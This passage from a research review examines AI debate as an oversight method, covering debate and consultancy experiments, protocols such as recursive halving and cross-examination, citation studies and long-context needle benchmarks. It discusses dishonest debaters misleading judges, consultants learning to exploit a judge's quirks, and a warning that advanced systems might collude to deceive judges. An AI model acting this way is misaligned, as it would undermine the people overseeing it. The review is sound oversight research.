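The true figure is probably in between. Fresh readers make mistakes, and some of the questions are debatable even after strict selection. Michael and colleagues, who selected their questions in a similar way, asked debaters afterwards whether the official answers were correct. The debaters rated about 10% of the answers arguable and another 3% probably or definitely wrong. From these ratings, the researchers estimated a ceiling of 92.5% on accuracy. If that is the reader baseline, the human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment recovered 86% of the gap.

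The pooled verdicts suggest that the 97% is too high. A group of judges who had never seen the stories scored at least 95%. If readers would score only 89% on the same questions, debate would have recovered more than 120% of the gap. The simplest explanation is that the selected questions were easier than the average hard question, and that readers would also have scored above 89% on them, although it is possible for a good debate to be clearer than the story.

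The unaided baseline of 60% is also uncertain because it comes from a separate set of only 24 questions. If people would have scored 50% on the main set, the share of the gap recovered with perfect readers would be 76% instead of 70%.

It is well established that both kinds of judge gained about 28 points over their unaided baselines. The difference between 62% and 97% comes almost entirely from their different denominators, so it doesn't show that people made better use of the debates than the model did. Settling the matter would have taken little time by comparison, since one person could read all 47 stories in about 17 hours and the human experiments took over a thousand hours.

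### When debaters become more persuasive

An oversight method for superhuman systems has to keep working as those systems get better at arguing. To see whether debate does, Khan and colleagues compared 20 debaters of different strengths. They built these from four models by varying the number of attempts at each argument and whether there was a round of criticism and revision. A tournament gave each debater an Elo rating, the measure used in chess, which depends only on how often a player wins, so they could measure persuasiveness without knowing the right answers.

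Each debater then argued against a copy of itself. The judge found the right answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive, but in consultancy, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

Some arithmetic shows why consultancy is so vulnerable. Let c be the share of cases in which the judge believes a consultant with the right answer, and w the share in which the judge believes one with the wrong answer. Since each happens half the time,

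accuracy = ½ × (c + 1 − w).

If c is 80% and w is 40%, the judge is right 70% of the time. If a more persuasive consultant raises these to 90% and 70%, accuracy falls to 60%. If the judge always believes the consultant, accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. Greater persuasiveness lowers accuracy whenever it helps the wrong answer more than the right one. Khan and colleagues think this happened because their models, which had been trained to be helpful and honest, were already good at defending true answers and had more room to improve at defending false ones.

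In a debate the judge can't believe both sides, so persuasiveness that helps them equally cancels out, leaving only any advantage one side has in its material. In these experiments the debater arguing for the right answer had that advantage, and it grew as debaters became more skilled. Better debaters used more and longer verified quotes and made up fewer, and a story usually contains better quotes for the right answer than for the wrong one.

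The results with human judges fit this pattern. When Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with two weaker models, judges became less accurate in debates, and the weaker models were also less convincing as consultants. When Michael and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with skilled humans, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy, though neither change was significant by itself. Radhakrishnan, however, found no strong link between debater strength and judge accuracy.

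Training a debater is a harder test of the judge than picking the best of 16 arguments, because a model in training can discover tricks that work on the judge and repeat them. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, by having it debate copies of itself, without telling it which answers were correct. At each turn the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and training made it more likely to produce speeches like the one that left the judge more confident in that side at the end of the debate.

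Their judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had trained further on human verdicts. Before that training, it sided with consultants 72% of the time, which would have made consultancy too easy a baseline to beat. The judge was also a much more capable model than the debaters, whose only advantage was that they had read the story.

After self-play training, the debater won 82.5% of its debates against its earlier version, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training also made consultants more persuasive, and the judge believed them about half the time, up from 36%, but its accuracy didn't change. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, had found that accuracy fell as consultants got stronger. Arnesen and colleagues suspect this was partly because the judge in that study was too trusting, since it agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time.

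After training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before. The consultants seem to have quoted less, and they repeated themselves more. A second judge, GPT-4o, ranked the debaters almost exactly as the first judge had (a correlation of 0.98), but agreed much less about the consultants (0.51). The consultants had apparently learned to exploit the first judge's quirks. Such tricks may look worse to a judge who also hears from an opponent.

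Researchers have kept using the design. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), for example, evolves debating strategies on QuALITY questions with the story hidden from the judge. Accuracy has risen among small models and models from 2023, but a much stronger debater might still find a way to win with false answers. Michael and colleagues make the same point about their student debaters, who may have missed winning strategies for the dishonest side or given up too soon. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also warns that two advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge instead of opposing each other, and nobody designed these experiments to detect that.

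### Was it the debate or the quotes?

Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three kinds of consultancy, which let them check how much it matters that debaters can expose each other's errors.

| Protocol | What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side only | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, neither having seen the other | 75% |
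| Debate | Both sides together, each able to answer the other | 77% |

Judges were 9 points more accurate with debate than with ordinary consultancy. Hearing from both sides accounts for 4 of those points, and reading their arguments side by side accounts for another 3. Only the remaining 2 could come from the debaters' replies to each other. Judges were just as accurate with single-round debates, which allowed no replies, as with two-round debates.

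This helps explain why Michael and colleagues and Parrish and colleagues disagree. Additional rounds of debate probably weren't the reason, at least for AI judges, who did as well with one round as with more in this experiment and did best after one or two in the study by Khan and colleagues. Radhakrishnan's debaters also had only one round, and their arguments still helped. The judge's questions don't seem to be the reason either, since Khan's human judges were equally accurate with and without them. The most likely remaining explanation is whether the story was hidden from the judges. Judges who can skim a story learn something from it themselves, and the arguments don't add much.

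Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) reach a similar view in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, and infer that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats the objection that verified quotes and privileged access to the text limit what QuALITY can show about debate.

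Khan and colleagues tested the role of quotes directly. They let debaters use only verified quotes, only arguments in their own words, or both. The AI judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was most accurate with quotes alone. Adding arguments to the quotes made the judge worse, just as the online workers in the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues had done best with passages and no arguments. (Khan and colleagues kept both in their main experiments because people find bare quotations awkward to read.)

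Their human judges seem to have worked this out for themselves. Of the 16 who answered a survey, 13 (81%) said they relied mostly on quotes to decide.

The quotes also explain many of the failures. Khan and colleagues read every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer and labelled the causes, often more than one per case. The rates they report imply about 57 wrong verdicts in debates. In 67% of these, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotes badly, often leaving out a passage from the story that proved its point or refuted its opponent. In 25%, the judge misread the debate or overlooked key evidence. The main problem in consultancy, found in 74% of the errors, was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a consultant who was hiding it.

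Michael and colleagues found much the same with human debaters. The honest side failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, and the judge stopped after one round in a quarter of those debates.

Most of these errors look fixable. A model that reads the story more carefully should find the decisive passage, and judges can learn to be patient. But in 26% of the debate errors that Khan and colleagues examined, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes, and in 14% it was only implicit in the story, so the judge would have had to make a large inference. These percentages are rough, because they represent only about 15 and 8 cases, some of them counted in both groups. They are also probably lower than they would be for texts in general, because many QuALITY questions depend on just a paragraph or two.

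An example from the second experiment by Parrish and colleagues shows how hard such a question can be. The question is what mainly concerns an alien ship that is carrying human captives. The correct answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is the same except that bounty hunters replace the masters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship says that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. One of them argued that people who want their captives undamaged are probably bounty hunters. The best reply is that the story never mentions any bounty hunters, but a debater can't prove that by quoting a passage.

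## Which claims about a long text can be checked without reading all of it?

If the alien-ship story had a bounty hunter in it, one quotation would prove it. It has none, so a judge working alone has to read the whole story to be sure of that. How much a judge has to read depends on the claim, as these examples about an imaginary novel show.

| Claim | Reading needed to confirm it | Reading needed to refute it |
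|---|---|---|
| A letter arrives at the house | One passage | The whole novel |
| No letter ever arrives | The whole novel | One passage |
| At least five letters arrive | Up to five passages | The whole novel |
| Exactly five letters arrive | The whole novel | Up to six passages if there are more, the whole novel if there are fewer |
| More letters arrive in the first half than in the second | The whole novel | The whole novel |
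| The letters turn the sisters against each other | Perhaps the whole novel, and even then readers may disagree | The same |

To settle an exact count or a comparison, the judge needs every relevant passage and some assurance that there are no others. Claims about theme or motive are even harder to check, because there may be no short list of passages that would convince someone who hasn't read the rest. This problem also contributed to some of the judges' errors in Khan and colleagues' debates.

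### What an opponent's silence can prove

The table assumes that the judge works alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate as a way to supervise AI, describes how two opposed debaters can reduce how much the judge has to read. When the material is too big to show the judge, the debaters reveal small parts of it, and the rules must ensure that these parts are genuine. The later experiments use verified quotes for this purpose.

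Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, claims that no letter ever arrives in the novel. If she is wrong, her opponent Bob can win by quoting the passage where one arrives. If Bob has read the novel carefully and wants to win but quotes no such passage, the judge has good reason to believe Alice without reading any of the novel.

Irving and colleagues informally tried a similar game using a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge couldn't see. Each debater could talk freely but reveal only one pixel. If Alice lied about a pixel's colour, Bob could expose her by revealing that pixel, so if he didn't, he was conceding that she had told the truth. They found that lying was extremely difficult when the players were skilled.

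They also ran an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits correctly from random pixels, and 88.9% when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels. The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the pen strokes. The honest debater therefore couldn't reveal the blank space where an 8 would have had ink, just as quotations can't show that something is absent from a text. This is probably why most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9.

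### Counting by halves

Irving and colleagues show how to check an exact count with little work, using the number of primes below some limit as their example. The same method works for a text. Suppose two debaters disagree about how many letters arrive in a million-word text, which is divided into 2,000 passages of 500 words. Each debater gives a count for each half of the text, and the two counts must add up to that debater's total. Since the totals differ, the debaters' counts must differ for at least one half. The judge picks a half on which they differ and asks both debaters to divide it again.

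| Passages | Alice's count | Bob's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2,000 | 37 | 41 |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 17 | 21 |
| 1,001 to 1,500 | 9 | 12 |
| 1,251 to 1,500 | 5 | 7 |
| ... | ... | ... |
| 1,322 only | 0 | 1 |

Eleven halvings narrow the debaters' disagreement from 2,000 passages to one. The judge reads that passage in about two minutes and looks for a letter. Reading the whole text at 240 words a minute would take 69 hours. A text twice as long would add only one halving.

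The method assumes that the whole is the sum of its parts and that one debater is honest and competent. The second assumption is needed because the judge learns from the last passage only which debater is wrong about that passage. If both debaters have missed the same letter, the judge won't find out. If Alice has overlooked one letter and Bob has invented ten, the halvings might lead to the letter Alice overlooked, and the judge would side with Bob even though his total is much further from the truth.

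Irving and colleagues point out that the debaters need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one might tell lies that the other can't refute. Using the same model for both sides would make them equally strong, but both copies may well overlook the same letters.

### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure the judge's work by what they call debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits (yes-or-no pieces of information) that a judge must look up in the text and the debaters' statements to reach the right verdict. The verdict must be right whatever the dishonest debater does, as long as the honest one plays as well as possible.

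This number can't be too small, because after looking up each bit the judge has at most two places to go next, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. A judge who looks up k bits therefore has fewer than 2ᵏ places they could visit. If the answer can depend on any bit of the text, every bit must be among those places. For a text of a million bits, k must be at least 20, because 2¹⁹ is only about half a million.

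A technique called cross-examination comes close to this minimum. One debater writes out every step of a calculation, the other points to a single faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. In the letters example, Alice would write a running total after each of the 2,000 passages. If her final total is wrong, the running total must change by the wrong amount at some passage, and Bob points to that passage. The judge reads it and the totals before and after it.

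This takes one round of debate instead of 11. Naming one passage out of 2,000 takes 11 bits, so Bob gives the judge about as much information in one round as the judge got from the 11 halvings.

More generally, if a calculation consists of s simple steps with two inputs each, the judge needs at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits: enough to identify the step, plus its result and its two inputs. For a trillion steps that is about 43.

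These results assume debaters who never overlook an error and a judge who applies a fixed rule perfectly. They also leave out how much the debaters have to write, which could be a lot. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list tests with real language models as an open problem, so the small numbers are a reason to run experiments, but we can't yet use them to estimate how much time people would save.

### Claims that a single error can overturn

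Cross-examination depends on Bob being able to find the faulty step. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, designed a protocol in which he doesn't have to. In their example, Alice defends a claim that the judge will accept if most published papers on the subject support it, and she lists two thirds of the papers as supporting it. If there is really no majority, she must have misreported at least

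2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

of all the papers, which is a quarter of those on her list. If Bob checks one listed paper at random, he has at least a one in four chance of catching her. Ten independent checks would catch her about 94% of the time.

Now suppose that Alice lists 50 papers out of 99. One false entry would overturn her majority, and checking one entry at random would find it only one time in 50, so Bob has to check all 50 to be sure. A claim about every item in a list, such as "No letter arrives in any of these 2,000 passages", is the hardest kind to spot-check, because one exception among thousands of items makes it false.

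The protocol therefore lets Bob object if Alice's argument depends too heavily on each piece of evidence, and Alice loses if he is right. Otherwise he picks a piece at random, weighted by its importance, and Alice has to support it with further evidence, and so on until the judge can check a piece directly. The number of debates needed still rises quickly with the number of levels. If Bob has a one in four chance of picking a false claim at each of three levels, he catches Alice in only one debate in 64 on average, so they have to repeat the debate many times.

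Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only for verdicts on individual questions. When Bob has to find the flaw himself, he faces a different problem, called obfuscated arguments, in which Alice's argument contains an error that neither of them can locate.

A rough claim about a long text, with plenty of margin for error, takes much less reading to check than an exact one. A judge could read a small random sample of chapters to test whether about two thirds of all the chapters mention money. The same sample would be almost useless for telling whether the text contains 37 letters or 38.

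### When a passage depends on distant ones

Halving fails when the answers for the two halves don't determine the answer for the whole text. Suppose the debaters disagree about how many different people visit the house. If 12 people visit in the first half and nine in the second, the total could be anything from 12 to 21, because some people may visit in both. The debaters can avoid this problem by counting only each person's first visit, but then a judge reading passage 1,322 has to know whether the visitor has been there before. Confirming that there was no earlier visit would mean reading all 1,321 earlier passages, so the judge must rely on the other debater to quote an earlier visit if there was one.

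A disagreement about how many lies the narrator tells is harder to settle. In passage 1,322 the narrator mentions spending Tuesday at home, and the judge can't tell from those 500 words whether that is true. A debater may be able to quote a later passage in which a neighbour remembers seeing the narrator in town that day. The judge then has two passages to read, but the other debater may reply that the neighbour is unreliable and quote a third. The debate can still work if the argument ends after a few quotations.

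Sometimes the debate won't end, as when the debaters disagree about slowly building resentment of the kind Wu and colleagues described. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debate works perfectly when the judge can combine evidence by a simple operation such as addition, but that whether debate works in general is unclear. When an argument rests on many weak pieces of evidence, they suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it is overstated. They expect this to need testing, since people often find such arguments hard to judge.

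### Letting the judge choose what to check

In the halving protocol, the rules lead the judge to a passage that matters. An experiment described on an internet forum shows what can happen when judges choose for themselves. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, and prepared 106 questions that each required several facts from a description. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, read the description and debated each question three times. The judge, which couldn't see the description, was either a third copy or the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

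Before deciding, the judge could ask an "oracle" whether the description supported particular statements from the debate. The oracle was another copy of Llama 3.3 70B that had access to the description, and it could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table gives the share of debates won by the debater with the wrong answer.

| Judge | No queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 20 queries |
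|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Both judges did worse with a few queries than with none. The experimenter looked at the debates that a judge had got right without queries and wrong with them, and found two main causes. One was that the judge asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater and the oracle rejected it, which happened in about 60% of the larger judge's cases. For instance, the judge once asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description included the payment but nothing about whether it was disputed, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed" instead of "no".

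In about 80% of its cases, the smaller judge asked the oracle about a statement by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant. When the oracle confirmed the statement, the judge concluded that the dishonest debater had the better argument.

The larger judge's increase from 1.9% to 8.8%, or from about six debates to 28 out of 318, is unlikely to be chance. The zero for 20 queries is less informative because it comes from only 39 debates, so the true rate could still be around 7%. The larger judge was right 98% of the time with no access to the text, which suggests the wrong answers were easy to recognise or poorly defended. There was no unaided baseline to show how much the debates helped.

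The experimenter attributes the oracle's mistakes more to the design than to debate. The smaller judge's mistake seems more important, because a confirmed fact helps only if the answer depends on it. Both debaters could accept the fact and still disagree about the answer. Limiting queries to statements that the debaters dispute might prevent some of these errors.

People might also use the queries better than these models did. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that debates about unfamiliar scientific topics raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, but helped AI judges in some cases and hurt them in others.

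### Do citations help people catch errors?

Many AI products already offer a limited check by citing passages or documents in support of their answers. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check AI-generated answers about three popular-science articles. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs a search program ranked most relevant to the answer, and a third had an explanation by an AI model told to justify the answer.

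| What people had | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% |

The last column follows from the others. If w is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, then

answers accepted − accuracy = 0.6w − 0.3,

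and the share of errors caught is 1 − w. The differences in overall accuracy could be chance, but they hide a large difference in the errors that people caught. With an AI explanation, people accepted nearly everything, which did little harm to their overall score because most of the answers were right.

The paragraphs saved time with little loss of accuracy, at least for simple facts such as where a study took place. For answers that summarised or listed several things, people did best with the full article, perhaps because the evidence for such answers is spread across the text. They were significantly less accurate with the AI explanation and somewhat less accurate with the paragraphs, though the difference with the paragraphs could be due to chance. The articles were short, and finding three relevant paragraphs in a text of a million words would be much harder.

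*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a larger experiment on general questions. The 308 participants relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with clickable sources, whereas explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers.

Pointing people to the evidence can also make them worse at spotting wrong answers. *HoT* (2025) tested a method in which a model highlights facts in a question and the parts of its answer that use them. The 63 students who checked answers to short maths and reading problems took 47 seconds per answer with highlights, compared with 62 without. With highlights, they recognised right answers more often (84% compared with 79%) but wrong answers much less often (55% compared with 72%). The highlights seem to have made answers look well supported whether or not they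 were.

Outside such tests, people may not look at the sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform studied. Even on ChatGPT, where they did so most, they clicked only about 12% of the time. Those who do click may land on the wrong evidence. *CiteVQA* (2026), a test with 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs, found that leading models often gave a correct answer but cited the wrong part of the document.

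More detailed citations can make people trust an AI less without making them rely on it less. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that breaks an AI answer and the scientific papers behind it into separate claims, then shows which claims in the answer lack support and which claims in the papers the answer leaves out. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the AI less than when they had ordinary citations, but they relied on it just as much when editing text it had written. They had limited time, and some found the extra information cluttered the screen.

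## What do needle tests show about a model that reads more than its judge?

A citation helps a judge only if the model has found the right passage, and in a text of a million tokens it may not have. Researchers usually check this with a needle test, in which they plant a fact in a long text and ask the model to find it. If the model fails, access to the longer text gives it no real advantage over its judge.

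### Planting a fact

The best-known needle test is Greg Kamradt's *Needle In A Haystack* (2023), a program for testing language models. The experimenter cuts filler text, originally essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham, to a chosen length and inserts an unrelated sentence, the needle, at a chosen depth. *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, a post on OpenAI's forum, gives the needle's wording: the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The experimenter then asks the model about San Francisco and checks whether the reply matches the needle. Repeating this with other lengths and depths shows where the model starts to miss the needle.

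The slides *LLM Context Length Testing* give the first results. GPT-4 was tested at 15 text lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, and 15 depths, or 225 combinations. In the longer texts, it began to miss the sentence when the sentence was between 10% and 50% of the way through. Claude 2.1 was tested on texts of up to 200,000 tokens and did worse as they got longer. The GPT-4 pattern is rough because each combination was tried only once or twice, and the forum user who repeated the test at 60,000 to 120,000 tokens found that GPT-4 located the sentence every time.

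Recent models get nearly everything right on this plain version, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call "largely saturated" in *Beyond Reward Engineering*. Google's *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash answers such questions very accurately wherever the fact lies, even when the text almost fills the context window. Wizwand's March 2026 ranking, *Simple Retrieval on Ruler S-NIAH*, lists GPT-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 at 100% on a similar one-needle task.

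### Harder needles

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that a needle is easier to find when it stands out from the surrounding text, as a sentence about sandwiches does in an essay about start-ups. The plain test is also easier because there is only one thing to find and the question repeats the needle's words.

In *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) removed the first of these. Their needles are sentences that assign "magic numbers" to keywords. In one task, the filler consists entirely of such sentences, and only one has the right keyword. In others, the model has to return every number assigned to a keyword, or the numbers for several keywords. The variable-tracking task scatters a chain of statements through the text, such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2, and the model must list every variable whose value is 12345. Other tasks require finding the most common words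 in a long list.

Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models at lengths of up to 128,000 tokens. Their minimum standard was the score of Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on texts of 4,000 tokens. All 17 models had advertised context windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only half met the standard at that length. Gemini 1.5 Pro met it at 128,000 tokens. Every other model had fallen below the standard by its advertised length.

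*NOLIMA* (2025) introduced a test that removes the words shared by the question and the needle. One needle says that a character called Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character can't eat brandade. To answer, the model has to know that brandade contains fish. The researchers tested 12 models with advertised windows of at least 128,000 tokens. At just 32,000 tokens, GPT-4o scored 69.7%, down from 99.3% on short texts, and ten of the others scored less than half as high as they had on short texts. Small open models still score poorly. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scores 36.7% at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000, while the smaller Qwen3-4B drops from 30.6% to 4.0%.

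MRCR (2024) is difficult because its needles are almost identical. A long conversation might contain eight poems about the sea, and the model has to reproduce the sixth. It must find all the poems and keep track of their order, not just recognise the topic. Xu and colleagues cite MRCR and RULER as evidence that models get much worse when there are many scattered items to find.

That was still true of leading models in the first half of 2026. On the eight-needle version, at lengths between 512,000 and a million tokens, the website CodingFleet lists 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 74.0% for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra then scored 96.3% at those lengths and 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, according to the software developer Simon Willison. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) warns against comparing MRCR scores from different sources, since models may run with different amounts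 of reasoning. But that difference probably can't explain an improvement from 37% for GPT-5.4 to 96% for GPT-6 Astra.

### Scattered facts and warnings against invention

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, tested whether it matters how facts are spread through a text. Their filler was Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a series of novels and stories totalling about two million tokens, which they shortened to various lengths by summarising parts. They added invented facts about the characters so that a model couldn't answer from memory, and asked 30 questions at a time. Some answers appeared word for word in the text, some had to be inferred, and some weren't there.

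In one set of tests, the researchers put all the facts in a single paragraph. In another, they scattered ten facts in one of nine patterns, such as evenly throughout, mostly near the middle or mostly at the two ends. They ran each test with an ordinary prompt and again with a warning not to make anything up and to say so if the text didn't mention the answer.

The table shows the share of word-for-word facts that four low-cost models found when the text filled their context windows. The figures for scattered facts are averages over the nine patterns.

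| Model | Length of text (tokens) | Facts together | Together, with warning | Facts scattered | Scattered, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 99% | 97% | 81% | 81% |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 89% | 72% | 72% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 68% | 67% | 34% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 99% | 97% | 98% | 89% |

Scattering the facts halved Claude Haiku's score and lowered Gemini's by 18 points. It barely changed DeepSeek's score under the ordinary prompt, but DeepSeek's text was only an eighth as long as Gemini's.

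The warning mainly affected GPT-5 mini. When the facts were placed together, it became better at recognising when an answer wasn't in the text (90%, up from 73%), but it also missed many more facts that were there. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili point out that a model could score 100% on the missing facts by refusing to answer anything. A false "not mentioned" is hard for a judge to refute, because the judge has to find the passage that the model missed.

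Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-5 mini found all ten facts when most of them were near the two ends of the text and none when they were bunched tightly around the middle. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this "distributional collapse" and blame the effort of keeping track of dispersed facts. But GPT-5 mini also found all ten when they were spread evenly through the text, so their position in the middle seems a more likely cause. The researchers ran only one quiz for each pattern and prompt, so a single bad run could have produced all ten misses, but their significance test treats the misses as independent.

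### Finding the evidence and using it

When a model gives a wrong answer to a question about a long text, it may have failed to find the evidence, or found it and failed to use it. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tried to tell these failures apart by having models cite the numbered lines that supported each answer.

One of their tests used questions that needed two to four facts from different news articles. In one condition, a search program ranked short passages from 609 articles by similarity to the question, and the model read only the top ones. In the other, the model read every article that contained a needed fact plus 20 others, about 58,000 tokens. The table shows the results for 50 questions.

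| Model | Right with top 10 passages | Right with top 200 passages | Right with all the relevant articles | Right with all the relevant articles, and every needed line cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 76% | 86% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 74% | 82% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 66% | 78% | 28% |

Across a larger set of 2,255 questions, the search program's top ten passages included at least one needed fact 82% of the time, but all of them only 19% of the time. This supports the paper's title, although Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the models that read whole articles, since somebody had already found the right articles for them.

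The models also had trouble with reading. The top 200 passages contained all the needed facts for 90% of the 50 questions, but the models still got between a quarter and a third of the answers wrong. The top ten passages contained all the facts for only 28% of the questions, yet the models got far more than 28% right. They must often have guessed, or answered from partial evidence or memory, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model found what it needed in the text.

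Banerjee and colleagues also adapted NoLiMa to texts of up to a million characters. In one version, they planted a second fact, such as that brandade contains fish, alongside the one about the vegan. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash each cited both facts at least 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the first 65% of the time and the second only 21%, perhaps because it had already learned in training what brandade was. To test whether models were relying on the text or on their training, the researchers replaced the second fact with a false one, such as that falafel contains minced lamb. Most models did worse, especially at giving the right answer together with the right citations.

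Asking for citations sometimes improved the answers themselves. In single-needle tests with texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, it raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 percentage points.

### What a judge can check with a search function

Planted facts have two advantages for studying oversight. The experimenter knows the right answer, however long the text is, because they put it there. An invented fact also can't already be in the judge's memory, as some of the QuALITY stories may have been.

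The judge barely needs help in a needle test, because anyone who has the text on a computer can search for "San Francisco" and read the planted sentence within seconds. Suppose judges with a search function get 98 out of 100 questions right and people who read the whole text get all 100. A single extra correct answer would then count as recovering half the gap. The experimenter could take the search function away, but a real supervisor would have one. Even without it, one verified quote would usually settle a debate, because the debater with the wrong answer would have no rival sentence to quote.

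Most of the harder versions have the same weakness, because a task that is hard for a language model can be easy for a person with ordinary software. In variable tracking, the judge searches for 12345 and finds X1, searches for X1 and finds X2, and so on. A short program can count the most common words. In MRCR, a search for the request brings up all eight poems in order, and the judge only has to count to six. The same applies to AbsenceBench, a 2025 test that Willison describes, in which a model sees a text and a copy with parts removed and must identify what is missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 71% at best, but a program that compares two files would find the missing lines at once.

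NoLiMa looks more promising, since the question gives the judge no useful word to search for. Software that searches by meaning doesn't help much either. In the version with two planted facts, Banerjee and colleagues' search program had to return 920 lines from a text of a million characters to be sure of including both. Those lines came to 217,152 characters. At about six characters per word, counting spaces, and 240 words a minute, reading them would take

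217,152 ÷ 6 ÷ 240 ≈ 151 minutes.

But a judge supervising a model also has the model's answer. If the answer is "Stuart", the judge can search for that name, find the sentence about his diet and look up brandade. This check takes a minute or two, whereas finding the answer without the model could take hours.

The judge loses this advantage when the answer contains nothing to search for. If the model says that every character in the novel could eat brandade, the judge could look for vegans, fish allergies and people who can't stand cod, but could never be sure of having thought of everything. If the question asks for all the characters who can't eat it, the judge can check each name on the model's list but can't easily tell whether one is missing. Exact counts raise the same difficulty. The results with news articles suggest that a search program won't solve this, because it finds one relevant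 passage far more often than it finds all of them.

An oversight method could help with a needle test of this kind. In a debate, for example, the second model could win by naming a vegan whom the first had left out. However, the experimenter would no longer be certain of the right answer, because the novel may already have had a vegan in it before any facts were planted, and somebody would have to read it to rule that out.

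## How well do models combine evidence spread through a long text?

Several benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, consist of synthesis tasks, whose answers depend on many parts of a long text together. These benchmarks rely on readers who have just finished a novel and could rule out a wrong answer about it at once.

If a model that has read a long text is to stand in for a superhuman one, its ability to combine evidence matters more than its ability to find planted facts. A model that can find any sentence in a novel but can't work out why the heroine leaves her husband is a poor reader. We learn little from putting that model before a judge about how to supervise something that knows more than its supervisor.

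### Claims written by readers of new novels

*One Thousand and One Pairs* introduced a benchmark called NoCha ("A Novel Challenge"). As Kim and colleagues had done for summaries, the researchers recruited people who had already read recent novels, 23 in all. These readers wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about the same event or character. The pairs cover 67 books averaging 127,000 tokens. All but four of the books came out in 2023 or 2024, so models were unlikely to know them from training.

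The NoCha website gives an example from the novel *The Tainted Cup*. In the true claim, a character called Nusis can't work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, despite her professional skill. In the false claim, she can. The reader who wrote the pair explains that the supposed key is actually the cure for a poison.

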